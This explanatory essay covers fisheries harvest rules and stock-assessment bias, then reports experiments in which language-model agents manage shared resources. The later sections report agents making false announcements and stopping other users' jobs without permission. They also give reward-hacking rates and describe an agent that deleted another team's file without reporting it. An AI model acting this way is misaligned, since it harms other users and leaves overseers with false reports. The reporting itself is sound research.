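Accounting for natural variation can change the advice on how to rebuild a fish stock. An earlier analysis that left it out had concluded that an average overfished US stock could rebuild within ten years if fleets fished at 75 per cent of the rate that gives the maximum sustainable yield. *An Evaluation of Rebuilding Policies for U.S. Fisheries* repeated the comparison with natural variation and did not support that conclusion. The existing policy and the 40–10 rule did better overall. Better or more frequent stock assessments improved the results slightly but did not change which policies ranked highest.

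Some of these rules have been used in real fisheries. In 2011, when the southern bluefin tuna stock was at roughly 5 per cent of its unfished size, the countries that fish for it adopted a rule they had tested in simulation. By 2020 scientists estimated the stock at about 20 per cent. The countries had already cut quotas before they adopted the rule, so the rule doesn't explain all of the recovery, but they kept to it while the stock was growing and there was pressure to catch more.

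### The record of well-managed stocks

Ray Hilborn co-wrote the 1993 paper that called overexploitation inevitable, but he later reached a much more hopeful conclusion. *Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status* (Hilborn, Amoroso and colleagues, 2020) collected trends for formally assessed stocks, which supply about half of the world's reported marine catch. On average, these stocks were growing and had reached managers' proposed target sizes. According to the summary by the food-research group TABLE, regions with less-developed management had three times the harvest rate and half the abundance.

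Britten, Duarte and Worm (2021) pointed out in *Recovery of assessed global fish stocks remains uncertain* that an average can hide large differences between stocks. Suppose nine stocks are at half their target size and one is at 5.5 times its target. The mean is on target, even though nine of the ten stocks are far below it. The geometric mean is 64 per cent of the target and the median is 50 per cent. The hopeful conclusion therefore depends partly on which average researchers choose.

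The UN's global figures are less encouraging. According to Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026), the FAO found that fleets were fishing 62.4 per cent of 2,665 stocks sustainably. Down To Earth's *UNOC3* (2025) explains that the FAO calls a stock overfished when it is below 80 per cent of the size that gives the maximum sustainable yield. In the one-equation fishery, that threshold is 400 kilotonnes, which is also where the sliding rule starts to cut the catch.

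The previous figure was 64.5 per cent. Part of the fall comes from changes in method and newly included stocks, according to Wyke's *Five takeaways from the FAO's SOFIA Report 2026* (2026), an article for the Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies seafood. The total wild catch has stayed between 86 and 94 million tonnes since the late 1980s, according to FAO's *SOFIA 2026* (2026), so it is little help in identifying any trend.

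Sustainable stocks made up 62.4 per cent of assessed stocks but supplied 72.6 per cent of the assessed catch by weight. The FAO and the Marine Stewardship Council both take this gap as a sign that people manage large, productive stocks better. But overfished stocks also produce less. If each healthy stock yields 100 kilotonnes and each overfished one yields 64, as the one-equation fishery does at a stock of 200, the healthy 62.4 per cent supply 72 per cent of the catch. The gap could therefore appear even if people managed stocks of every size equally well.

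The differences between groups of fish stocks are harder to explain away. Just over 91 per cent of assessed tuna stocks are sustainable, as are all 15 monitored stocks in the Antarctic, compared with 58 of 127 in the Mediterranean and Black Sea.

### Good management or good circumstances?

These comparisons don't prove that management made the difference. Manuel Barange, who directs the FAO's fisheries division, told Mongabay that tuna attract money for stock assessments because they are lucrative, while managing low-value stocks such as Senegal's sardinella the same way would be "financially crippling". Valuable fish also attract more fishing, so it is unclear which way a stock's value biases the comparison. Rich countries can also afford more surveys and patrols, and fishers there who lose their jobs have other ways to make a living.

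Mora, Myers and colleagues (2009) surveyed 1,188 experts about 209 national fishing zones for *Management Effectiveness of the World's Marine Fisheries*. Rich countries had better science and enforcement, but they also had larger subsidies and more fishing capacity. They scored higher overall mainly because poor countries were more likely to let foreign fleets in. When foreign access was left out of the score, rich and poor countries had similarly low averages. Only 5 per cent of zones scored in the top quarter of the scale.

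Wealth doesn't guarantee good management, as the northern cod also showed. The Mediterranean has several rich countries on its northern shore and the worst record of any region. Rich countries may also owe some of their good results to fishing elsewhere. A country that protects its own fish but sends its boats to West Africa will look like a better manager than it is. In a third of the poorer zones surveyed, foreign fleets from the European Union, the United States, Japan, South Korea, China or Taiwan did most of the fishing.

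Following the same stock before and after a policy change removes many of these differences. Melnychuk and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying management actions that promote sustainable fisheries*, did this with the management histories of 288 stocks. Rebuilding plans quickly reduced fishing pressure and were the most important factor in recovery, and rules that tie the quota to stock size also helped. Governments usually adopt a rebuilding plan when a stock is at its worst, so some recovery might have happened anyway. But luck doesn't explain why fleets fished less, and fishing less is a plausible cause of recovery, so this is better evidence for the rules than any comparison between countries.

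### When assessments are too optimistic

All of this evidence relies on stock assessments, as does a harvest rule. Edgar, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries*, checked the assessments of 230 stocks against later ones. For example, they compared the estimate scientists made in 2010 of that year's stock with the newest assessment's estimate for the same year. The newest estimate should usually be more accurate because it uses more years of data.

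The older assessments overestimated stock size, relative to its historical maximum, by 11.5 per cent on average, and were too high for 66 per cent of stocks. Seventeen per cent of the old estimates were more than one and a half times the newest figure, and 8.5 per cent were more than double. A 50 per cent overestimate is enough to triple the catch from a depleted stock under the sliding rule above.

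The errors were worst for overfished stocks. Old assessments often showed these stocks growing in their final year or two, but the growth disappeared when new data arrived. Edgar and colleagues call this a "phantom recovery". It is particularly harmful because the manager overestimates both how many fish there are and how well the current policy is working. If today's assessments have similar errors, 24 of the 230 stocks have collapsed to below a tenth of their maximum, rather than the 13 in official estimates. Edgar and colleagues found no sign that newer assessments were less biased.

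Steven Cadrin, a fisheries scientist, called the findings "invalid", partly because the newest assessment may be just as wrong as the older ones. Hilborn replied that many managers already look back at past errors and correct for them, and that the bigger problem is that nobody assesses half of the world's stocks. Both comments come from a news report that Saving Seafood (2024) reprinted in part.

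Cadrin's objection matters most for the claim about overfished stocks. Suppose the true size of each of 100 stocks is 40 per cent of its maximum, and every assessment is too high or too low at random. If researchers select the stocks that look worst in the newest assessments, they will mostly select ones whose newest assessment is too low. The older estimates for those stocks will then look too optimistic, even though no assessment was biased. The stocks that look healthiest will show the opposite pattern, and the study did find that older assessments had underestimated healthy stocks. Edgar and colleagues got similar results when they classified stocks by their condition five years earlier, a method that reduces this problem but may not remove it.

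Random errors can't as easily explain the average overestimate across all 230 stocks, because that average doesn't depend on sorting the stocks. So assessments are probably somewhat optimistic overall, but the size of the bias for overfished stocks and the count of 24 collapsed stocks are less certain.

Froese and Pauly (2024), in *Taking stock of global fisheries*, support the study and blame models that overestimate how productive a depleted stock is. They also report that 29 per cent of the stocks the FAO calls "maximally sustainably fished" are really overfished. The study's finding was much milder: 53 of its 230 stocks, instead of 41, had probably fallen below a fifth of their maximum. Froese and Pauly recommend simpler models and basing quotas on the lower end of the confidence interval when there is serious doubt. For northern cod in 2026, that would mean assuming 423,000 tonnes of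 spawning fish instead of 542,000, which would cut a proportional quota by 22 per cent.

This kind of caution rewards better surveys, since a narrower interval allows a larger catch. *Empirical validation of integrated stock assessment models to ensuring risk equivalence* argues that the risk of depleting a stock should be the same whether the data are good or bad. But a lower limit is only useful if the interval reflects the actual uncertainty. Edgar and colleagues found that estimates changed between assessments by far more than the stated uncertainty, because the intervals usually leave out the possibility that the model is wrong.

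A rule that tracks only the weight of the stock can also miss changes in the fish. *Over a century of global decline in the growth performance* found that an index combining how fast fish grow and how large they get fell by 9.1 per cent between 1908 and 2021 among species in managed fisheries, with no clear change among unmanaged or unfished species. Management probably didn't cause the decline, because governments tend to manage the most heavily fished species, and fishing removes large fish first. Still, the finding gives some support to Holling and Meffe's suspicion that a manager can hit a target for decades while the system itself changes.

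### Protection against one error can increase another

Even a very cautious rule can't protect against every kind of mistake. *Panaceas, uncertainty, and the robust control framework in sustainability science* (Anderies, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2007) compares a large class of feedback rules in a standard model that adds prices and costs to the one-equation fishery. The comparison is based on how much profit each rule would lose if the manager had a parameter wrong.

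The rule that performed best when every number was right could be very sensitive to errors in those numbers. Other rules were less sensitive to errors about biology, such as the growth rate, but more sensitive to errors about economics, such as the price of fish. Even mild robustness was hard to achieve. This tradeoff resembles Bode's law, though it was found by searching through rules in one model and does not come from a general theorem.

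An extreme example shows how such a conflict can arise. Suppose fish sell for $1 million a kilotonne, and catching a kilotonne costs $200 million divided by the stock in kilotonnes, so fishing gets more expensive as fish become scarce. One owner quickly fishes the stock down from 1,000 kilotonnes to 300, makes about $459 million and stops. Another takes 8 per cent of the stock every year forever, which leaves a stock of 800 kilotonnes and earns $48 million a year.

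| Mistake | Loss to the owner who sells quickly | Loss to the owner who fishes lightly |
|---|---|---|
| r is 0.2 instead of 0.4 | None | 33% |
| Price is 30% lower than expected | 46% | 40% |

Errors in the estimated growth rate don't affect the quick seller's profits because the plan doesn't depend on growth. In this example, those profits come from destroying most of the fish population, so making profits robust to biological error doesn't necessarily keep the population safe. A designer who asks for a "robust" rule has to decide which outcome should be robust, and to which mistakes.

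### Forty thousand futures for North Sea cod

Management strategy evaluation usually gives more weight to the scenarios that experts find plausible. Conradt, Funk and colleagues (2024), in *Robust fisheries management strategies under deep uncertainty*, considered what to do when experts can't agree on the weights, a situation researchers call deep uncertainty. Their proposed answer is robust decision making, which means looking for a policy that works acceptably in as many scenarios as possible instead of the one that does best on average.

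They simulated North Sea cod from 2030 to 2100. Fleets caught as much as 550,000 tonnes a year there in the 1980s, but recently only 40,000 to 50,000. The main uncertainty is how many young fish join the stock each year. One of the two equations they used is

young fish next year = α × S × e<sup>−βS − γT</sup>

where S is the weight of spawning fish and T is sea temperature. The number α sets how productive the spawners are, β how much crowding reduces their success, and γ how much warming does. The data fit these numbers so loosely that α varies almost thirtyfold between the bottom and top of the range that the study used. Conradt and colleagues combined many such values with two emissions scenarios and many levels of fishing, for 40,000 combinations in all.

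No policy kept the stock safe and the fishery profitable in every simulated future, even though each simulation started with a relatively healthy stock, unlike the real stock of North Sea cod. Uncertainty in the model mattered about as much as the amount of fishing.

The result is weaker evidence against modern harvest rules than it seems. Each simulated manager chose one yearly catch, or one percentage of the stock, and kept it for 70 years. The study did not test a sliding rule that lowers the percentage in bad years, or a manager who revises the rule after 20 years of warming. Some of the 40,000 futures may also be unrealistic. A high α can fit the past if γ is also high, because the two offset each other, so if the study drew them separately, many combinations would match the fishery's actual history poorly.

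Still, if warming leaves the North Sea able to support very few cod, no rule can protect both the cod and the fleet. The manager can then only choose how to divide the loss, and should state this in the rule in advance.

### Letting software find the rule

So far, people have chosen the shape of the rule and used computers to test it. In reinforcement learning, a program chooses actions, receives a numerical reward and learns which actions bring the most reward over time. *Deep reinforcement learning for conservation decisions* (Lapeyrolerie et al., 2022) introduced many ecologists to the method. *Pretty darn good control* (Montealegre-Mora et al., 2023) applied it to three interacting species, and *Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence* (Silvestro et al., 2022) used it to choose nature reserves. *Learning under uncertainty* (Smith and Guiver, 2026) instead used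 a method from control engineering, in which a simple formula determines when to abandon one policy and try another.

| Controller | What it observes | What it aims for | What researchers compared it with | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lapeyrolerie and colleagues, fishery example | Size of the stock | Total catch over time | The best possible policy, which theorists already knew | Simulation |
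| Montealegre-Mora and colleagues | Sizes of three populations | Value of the harvest over time | Two standard fishing rules | Simulation |
| Silvestro and colleagues | Maps of species and human pressure | Fewest species lost within a budget | Simple selection methods and existing planning software | Simulation, and on paper with real data on Madagascar's trees |
| Smith and Guiver | Any useful count of the population | A population that persists | Their own earlier scheme | Mathematical proof and simulation |

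The fishery example tested whether the method works. For a simple fish stock, the best policy is to catch everything above a certain level and nothing below it. The program learned to do nearly the same without being given the equation. With three species, it did better than both standard rules. Its policy was similar, but the amount of fish it left in the water depended on how many there were of the other species. People could have written that rule down once they had seen it, so a learned controller may be most useful as a source of ideas for rules that people can read, debate and enforce.

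The programs learn from a very large number of attempts, more than any real fishery can provide, so they train in a simulator. If the simulator is wrong, they can be badly wrong too. Rules that people test in simulation have the same weakness, and in both cases it helps to use many different simulated fisheries instead of one.

The choice of reward matters at least as much. Most of these programs give less weight to later rewards. Suppose a program counts next year's catch as worth 90 per cent of this year's, and a slow-growing fish population can increase by at most 5 per cent a year. A tonne of fish left in the water becomes at most 1.05 tonnes next year, which counts as only 0.945 tonnes caught today. If fishing is cheap enough, the program maximizes its reward by catching every fish now, and a better learning algorithm would only find this policy sooner. The mathematician Colin Clark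 showed in 1973 that a private owner could have the same incentive.

### Switching policies until one works

Smith and Guiver's controller needs no simulator. It is for a manager who has several policies to choose from, such as different ways of restoring habitat, and doesn't know which of them would let a population survive. The manager sets a desired population M and keeps a running score, s. In the simplest version, if this year's count y is below M, then

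s next year = s this year + 1/y

If the count is at or above M, the score stays the same. The manager changes policy whenever the score passes the next number in a list, for example 1, 3, 10, 41 and 206. The score rises faster when the population is small, so the manager gives up on a policy sooner. The gaps in the list grow very quickly, so each policy gets a longer trial each time its turn comes. Smith and Guiver proved that, under fairly general conditions, the scheme eventually settles on a policy that lets the population persist, if one exists. They also showed that it can tolerate delays in the measurements and some failures to carry out the chosen policy.

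"Eventually" can mean a long time. Suppose there are 800 animals, M is 1,000 and the manager counts in thousands. Policies A and B shrink the population by 20 per cent a year, and policy C increases it by 20 per cent. The manager uses A while the score is zero, B up to a score of 1, C up to 3, and then repeats the cycle.

| Years | Policy | Animals at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 640 |
| 2–3 | C | 922 |
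| 4–7 | A | 377 |
| 8–14 | B | 79 |
| 15–28 | C | 1,016 |

After the first year, the score jumps past B to C, the right policy. But the manager then abandons C because the population is still below 1,000, and loses more than 90 per cent of the animals before trying it again. A manager who noticed that the animals were increasing under C would have kept it. Smith and Guiver offer several variations that use more information to improve the early years, and these would matter a great deal in practice.

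The proof also assumes that a good policy can rescue the population from any size above zero. In the example, C works as well with 79 animals as it did with 640. If the animals could no longer find mates at that number, the controller would reach the right policy too late.

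## How AI agents manage renewable and shared resources in experiments

A reinforcement-learning controller learns to manage one fishery by trial and error in a simulator. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can skip that training, read a description of the fishery in ordinary language, and reply with how much to catch. This makes it more likely to be chosen as a steward with broad duties. Researchers have begun to test language models on simple resources that regrow and can run out. The models have failed in three main ways: they misjudged how the resource regrows, failed to cooperate with each other, or began by balancing several goals and drifted into pursuing only one.

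### A lake with five fishers

The best-known test is GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation. Five copies of the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month for 12 months, they choose their catches privately, see what the others took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100 tons. If fewer than five tons remain, the fishery collapses for good. Each agent can safely take ten tons a month. Two other versions, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic.

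In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) ran each version five times with each model. GPT-4o did best, lasting the full year in 53 per cent of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 47 per cent and GPT-4 Turbo at 40 per cent. Most of the others never lasted the year, and several emptied the lake in the first month. The better models overused the resource by 22 per cent more when they could not talk to each other. When a selfish newcomer joined an established group of four GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate fell to 33 per cent.

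Adding one sentence to each agent's memory increased the groups' average survival time by four months. The sentence said that if everyone took more than a certain amount, there would be less next month. Piatti and colleagues call this "universalization", after the moral question "What if everybody does that?" But the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable catch, so some of the improvement may have come from no longer having to calculate it, not from moral reasoning. When the models chose a harvest with no group to compete with, they picked a sustainable amount at most 30 per cent of the time. Their scores on this test also predicted very closely how long their groups survived, so much of the overharvesting that looked like greed was probably miscalculation.

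### Newer models in the same lake

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight newer models in a harder version of the fishery. Each agent needed seven tons a round to survive and could save any surplus. In some runs, the agents could also write laws as short computer programs, vote on them and be bound by those that passed. The game still lasted 12 rounds, with five runs per model in each condition.

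The crudest greed has almost disappeared. In 2024, between 11 and 47 per cent of harvests were so large that one agent took more than the whole group could sustainably catch. With the newer models, this happened in about 1 per cent of harvests at most. Their groups still often failed, especially when the lake's capacity shrank from 100 tons to 65:

| Model | Steady lake, no laws | Steady lake, with laws | Shrinking lake, no laws | Shrinking lake, with laws |
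|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 60% | 100% | 40% | 20% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All eight models | 52.5% | 75% | 5% | 5% |

*Share of runs that lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving, from Rehm.*

The improvement from laws in the steady lake may be partly due to chance, because it was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons.

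GPT-5.4 Mini's perfect score is less impressive than it looks. In the steady lake, the five agents equally divided a total catch of 35 tons a round, exactly what they needed to survive. In the shrinking lake, which can replace at most 32.5 tons a round, every run ended in the eighth round, about when a fixed quota of 35 tons would have emptied the lake. Like many fisheries managers, the model seems to have chosen a catch that suited one set of conditions and kept it when they changed. The shrinking lake was also a very demanding test, since the agents could feed everyone only by catching extra fish early and saving it, with no room for error.

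### Misjudging how a resource recovers

In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) had twenty copies of GPT-5 mini play a game for up to 40 turns. The agents built industry and weapons, could attack and steal from their neighbours, and used up a shared biosphere. If it ran out, everyone lost. In the instructions, the researchers deliberately misled the agents by saying that green industry could restore the biosphere, when it could only slow the loss. Every version of the game used this false description, so the experiment can't show how much harm the description did.

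When the biosphere started out large, 57 per cent of it remained at the end if the agents also learned the true size of the stock each turn, compared with 73 per cent if they didn't. (The paper's abstract reports the opposite.) There were only five runs in each condition, but a plausible reason is that agents who knew the stock was large saw less need for restraint. When the biosphere started out small, every run ended in extinction either way. The agents were wrong about how the stock grew, so knowing its size was of little use to them.

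Agents can also take too little. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes an experiment in which 16 agents each have four rounds to complete one job on either of two computer servers. One server is down at first and recovers in the third round, but the status report is always two rounds out of date. The situation resembles that of a closed fishery that recovers before the next survey, although a server is not a living stock.

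In controlled tests, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 agents that were not told a server could recover never tried it in 1,152 choices. After receiving a 69-word explanation and a more detailed status report, 58 per cent of the Luna agents and 99 per cent of the Haiku agents tried it. However, when nine Haiku agents learned that a request to the recovered server had worked, all nine chose it, even though it could handle only six jobs and the other server was idle.

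These failures resemble ecological collapses attributed to poor measurement. The agents often made reasonable choices given what they believed, but they had no survey to correct those beliefs in time. The server experiment also shows the harm in never experimenting, since one agent could have discovered the recovery for everyone by risking a request.

### Failing to cooperate

Selfish agents don't always have a reason to deplete a commons. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3 draw electricity from a shared reserve. The reserve regrew along the same kind of curve as the fish in the one-equation fishery. The agents could not communicate and were told to keep their own supply going.

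All three models preserved the reserve when total demand was no higher than the maximum it could replace. When demand was 20 per cent above that maximum, their requests over the first 12 rounds averaged 1.21 times the maximum. The reserve fell below its most productive level within five to seven rounds, which reduced the agents' later supply. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that entirely selfish users would have preserved the reserve if they had valued service in each round at 95 per cent of service in the round before. The agents behaved as if they cared much less than that about the future. Their requests alone can't show whether they were impatient or did not understand how slowly a depleted reserve recovers.

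People seem to manage shared resources better than at least one older model. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents in a game about picking apples from six trees. Apples regrow faster when more are left on the tree, and a tree dies if someone takes its last apple. Each group also faced a greedy bot and one to three shocks that destroyed 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the apples on average. The people usually still had apples and trees after 250 steps, whether or not they could talk. The GPT-4 agents tended to use up everything, although they did better when they could talk.

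The researchers then made the game four times longer, with slower regrowth. Only people played this version, because the GPT-4 groups had consistently run out of apples before step 250. Over 1,000 steps, people kept about 60 per cent of the trees. This is evidence that people can sustain such a resource, but it isn't a comparison with AI. GPT-4 was also far from the best model available by then, and it played from a written description of what the people saw on a screen.

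Cooperation is harder when agents can't trust each other. In Bhandary and colleagues' game, agents announced whom they would attack next, and 44 per cent of the announcements were false. The share rose to 65 per cent when the instructions allowed lying. In most false announcements, agents threatened an attack and then either did not attack or attacked a different target. They promised peace and then attacked in at most 2 per cent of cases. The study counts every mismatch as a lie, so its figures include agents that changed their minds.

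Even unreliable announcements reduced the share of games that ended in extinction from 40 to 7 per cent, though fewer individual agents survived. When agents could also see how truthful their neighbours had been, the share of the biosphere left at the end rose from 40 to 54 per cent. This fits Ostrom's evidence that users can look after a shared resource if they can see whether others keep to the rules.

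Rehm's agents sometimes knew what to do but voted against it. In the harshest version of the fishery, the lake could feed only four of the five agents. They often proposed laws to remove members but rarely passed them. In a separate test, Rehm had agents vote on one such law and changed only when the removal would happen and what voters saw. The law passed 8 per cent of the time when the ballot named the person who would go at once, and 55 per cent when the removal would come in a later crisis. In another test, agents voted on their own removal from a lake that could not feed everyone. After reading a note about duty to the community, 91 per cent agreed, compared with 2.5 per cent after a note about self-interest. A steward that must decide who goes without in a bad year should not be this sensitive to wording.

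This failure is most like the political failures in the explanation that blames both measurement and politics. Canada's government also knew in 1989 that it should cut the cod catch much further, but it was easy to identify who would bear the loss.

### One agent for everyone or one for each user

Having one agent serve every user is one way to avoid conflict between agents. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared this arrangement with teams in which each user had a separate agent. It tested five recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, in 77 scenarios involving a shared computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a queue for merging software changes, or a group order or booking. None of these resources regrows, so the study is about sharing rather than sustainable use.

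The coordinator did better in all four settings. With the computing budget, Claude Opus 5 as coordinator achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result, compared with 30 per cent for a team that could talk and 7 per cent for one that could not. Larger teams also had many agents that did nothing. In teams of four Claude Sonnet 5 agents, 66 per cent took some action, but in teams of 16 only 10 per cent did. Some GPT and Qwen agents instead repeatedly stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission.

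Having separate agents was only part of the problem. The teams had mostly lacked someone responsible for setting priorities. Teams of four or eight did better than the coordinator once they had a leader instructed to rank jobs by value. At the clinic, firmer instructions about booking urgent patients raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent for the coordinator.

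These results hardly test Scott's or Hayek's objection to central planning, though they might seem to favour such planning over local management. Scott and Hayek were concerned with knowledge that users never write down, and the coordinator here received every user's request in writing.

### Drifting from two goals to one

A single agent with full information can still fail. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini could keep a quantity within healthy bounds, as a body regulates its temperature. Each model completed ten runs of 100 steps for each task. At every step, the model saw its full history and a separate score for each goal.

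Both models mostly succeeded when they had to keep one quantity near a target of 100. With two quantities, they often did well for a while and then pushed one far too high. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities close to their targets for about 40 steps, then began adding to the second even though it was already too high. The second quantity ended 227 above its target. In another run, the model added larger and larger amounts, and the second quantity ended nearly 11,000 above its target.

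In another task, the models divided ten units at each step between two goals, with diminishing returns from each and a penalty for imbalance. Claude 3.5 Haiku began one run with a fairly even split, but from step 11 on it gave all ten units to the first goal. By the last step it was earning less than one point from the harvest and losing 460 for the imbalance. A reminder to balance the goals helped but did not prevent such failures.

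One explanation is that the models started copying their own recent answers instead of responding to the scores. If so, the drift should largely disappear when a model sees only the current state, which is enough information for these tasks. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also suggest that training may favour maximizing whenever a model is unsure. They don't report how often the failures happened, and some runs went well throughout. Both models are small and old by current standards, so newer ones may not have this problem.

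The result looks like central simplification, because the models pursued one goal at the expense of the other. The timing is closer to Holling and Meffe's account of an agency that succeeds at first and then forgets its purpose. Unlike the German foresters, who left grazing and acorns out of their tables, these models received a score for everything that mattered, so measuring more would not have helped. Giving them a target instead of something to maximize did not help either.

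The models also managed a small renewable food supply, but neither found a steady, productive harvest. Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much, which slowed regrowth. GPT-4o mini let the stock grow to its maximum and then took too little, often repeating a cycle of two, three and four units.

### What short games can't show

These experiments can't show whether a language model would manage a fishery well for decades. Most are too short even to reveal the failures that researchers have already found. A 12-round game would not have revealed GPT-4o mini's drift after 40 steps, yet recent studies that use GovSim, such as *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), still run for at most 12 months. Because the fish in GovSim can double every month, their population can grow as much in a year as the one-equation fishery's could in about 21 years at its fastest. But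 the agents make only 12 catch decisions, and their mistakes quickly become obvious.

If the five GovSim agents take 51 tons a month instead of the sustainable 50, the stock falls to 98, 94, 86, 70 and 38 tons, and they catch the last fish in the sixth month. In the one-equation fishery, a quota about 3 per cent too high took more than 80 years to exhaust the stock. GovSim's agents also know the exact stock and how fast it grows, while a real manager has to estimate both.

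None of the games tests Holling and Meffe's claim that steady control makes a system fragile. In GovSim, the fish double each month no matter how the agents have managed them, and Rehm's lake shrinks on a fixed schedule. The electricity reserve does wear out, but from heavy use rather than steady control. The agents also don't build pulp mills or borrow to buy bigger boats, so there is little chance of lock-in. A model could therefore get a perfect score without being able to notice that its own success was creating a risk.

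A more useful test would give one model the fishery with a quota of 90 kilotonnes, tell it that r is 0.4 when it is really 0.35, and add realistic errors to the yearly surveys. The model would have a hundred years to detect that the stock had not settled at 658 kilotonnes and cut the quota. In other runs, r could fall slowly while the catch stayed steady, as Holling and Meffe's account suggests. Running one model for a hundred decisions would also cost much less than running a team of agents that talk to each other every round.

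## Does the ecological record apply to an AI that steers a society or a biosphere?

The experiments with AI agents are too short to show how an AI would manage a fishery for decades, let alone a country. For now, the main reason to worry about a long-lived AI steward is an analogy with managed ecosystems. Set out step by step, the argument is:

1. People judge a steward by a few measured quantities.
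2. The system depends on processes that those measurements leave out.
3. Early success removes natural variation and makes people depend on the steward.
4. Success also hides any decline in the system.
5. So the longer and more tightly a steward controls a system, the larger the failure it risks.

AI makes parts of this argument stronger and other parts weaker.

### Judging a steward by a few numbers

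A fisheries minister can follow only a handful of figures, while an AI steward could track thousands. But somebody still has to decide how much each figure counts, and better sensors would not settle that. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), an expert assessment for the German Informatics Society, quotes a specialist in waste-sorting robots. Some customers want to process as much waste as possible, others want to recover the most recyclable material, and the company tunes its robots to suit each.

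A newer problem is that an AI may satisfy the measurement without properly doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, shows how often 20 AI models did this across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rate as 62.8 per cent, for Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash.

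Faisal describes a test in which an agent had to free up storage that several software teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. It did well if judged only by free space, much as German foresters did well by the timber tables while villagers lost their grazing.

The best models rarely cheated, so people could avoid much of this risk by choosing a steward carefully. But a steward would do a great many tasks, and an agent that cheats in 0.8 per cent of 1,000 daily tasks will cheat about eight times a day.

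Agents also copy each other's cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those without one. Catching one agent did not reliably stop others from cheating, since 34 per cent of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's attempt. If a steward consisted of many agents with shared records, a shortcut taken in one region could soon spread to the others.

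An AI steward that never cheated could still repeat the ecological failures, because most of the managers involved did not cheat either. The engineers who straightened the Kissimmee River honestly met their target of controlling its floods, but the project caused harm that the target did not account for.

### What the numbers leave out

AI may model processes that human managers could not. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure*, which Google DeepMind partly funded, argues that AI can reveal patterns that were previously too complex to study. Weather forecasting is good evidence of this. According to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), DeepMind's model forecasts hurricanes three days ahead as accurately as earlier models did two days ahead. When Hurricane Isaias approached the United States in October 2026, conventional models at first forecast a track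 towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start (Meszaros, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, 2026).

This is better prediction, but it isn't control. Nobody steers a hurricane, and a hurricane does not change course because of a forecast. Forecasters also find out quickly whether they were right. The US National Hurricane Center usually issues a full forecast every six hours while a storm lasts, so a month of storms gives it about 120 forecasts to check. A manager who surveys a fishery once a year would need 120 years to check as many. (The real gap is smaller, because successive forecasts of one storm resemble each other.)

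Even with these advantages, the center relies on human judgement. Dan Brown, its operations chief, told AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" their projections from one run to the next, so specialists decide which ones to trust and how to blend them. Brown also pointed out that the AI models learned from a baseline that came from physics-based models. Fisheries scientists have no equations as dependable as those for moving air.

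A steward's forecasts could also change what they describe. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, give the example of software whose house-price predictions influence real prices, which then influence its next predictions. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, describes a similar loop in policing. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but six of ten patrols happen to start in the first. Those six record more crime than the other four, so each week the software moves one more patrol to the first district. After four weeks all ten are there, and nobody is recording crime in the second. This can happen even if every patrol records exactly what it finds. A steward that sent its survey ships wherever they had last found fish would make the same mistake.

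Other gaps come from what nobody recorded. A biodiversity specialist told Schön and colleagues that volunteers' bird sightings in Germany cluster along roads because the volunteers were there. In waste sorting, a model trained at one plant failed at another nearby, and a company gave up on building a single model for all kinds of waste.

AI has an advantage over the planners James Scott criticised, because software could easily produce a different plan for every valley. But that only helps if the data include whatever makes the valleys different.

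### Variation and dependence

The evidence that control makes ecosystems fragile is mixed. In the simulations of lakes, fish and rangeland, the harm came from replacing fast swings with slow ones, and an AI steward could avoid that if its designers knew about the danger. Schön and colleagues are concerned instead that AI will remove diversity. They argue that social and ecological systems often owe their resilience to diversity and spare capacity, both of which look wasteful to anyone maximizing short-term efficiency.

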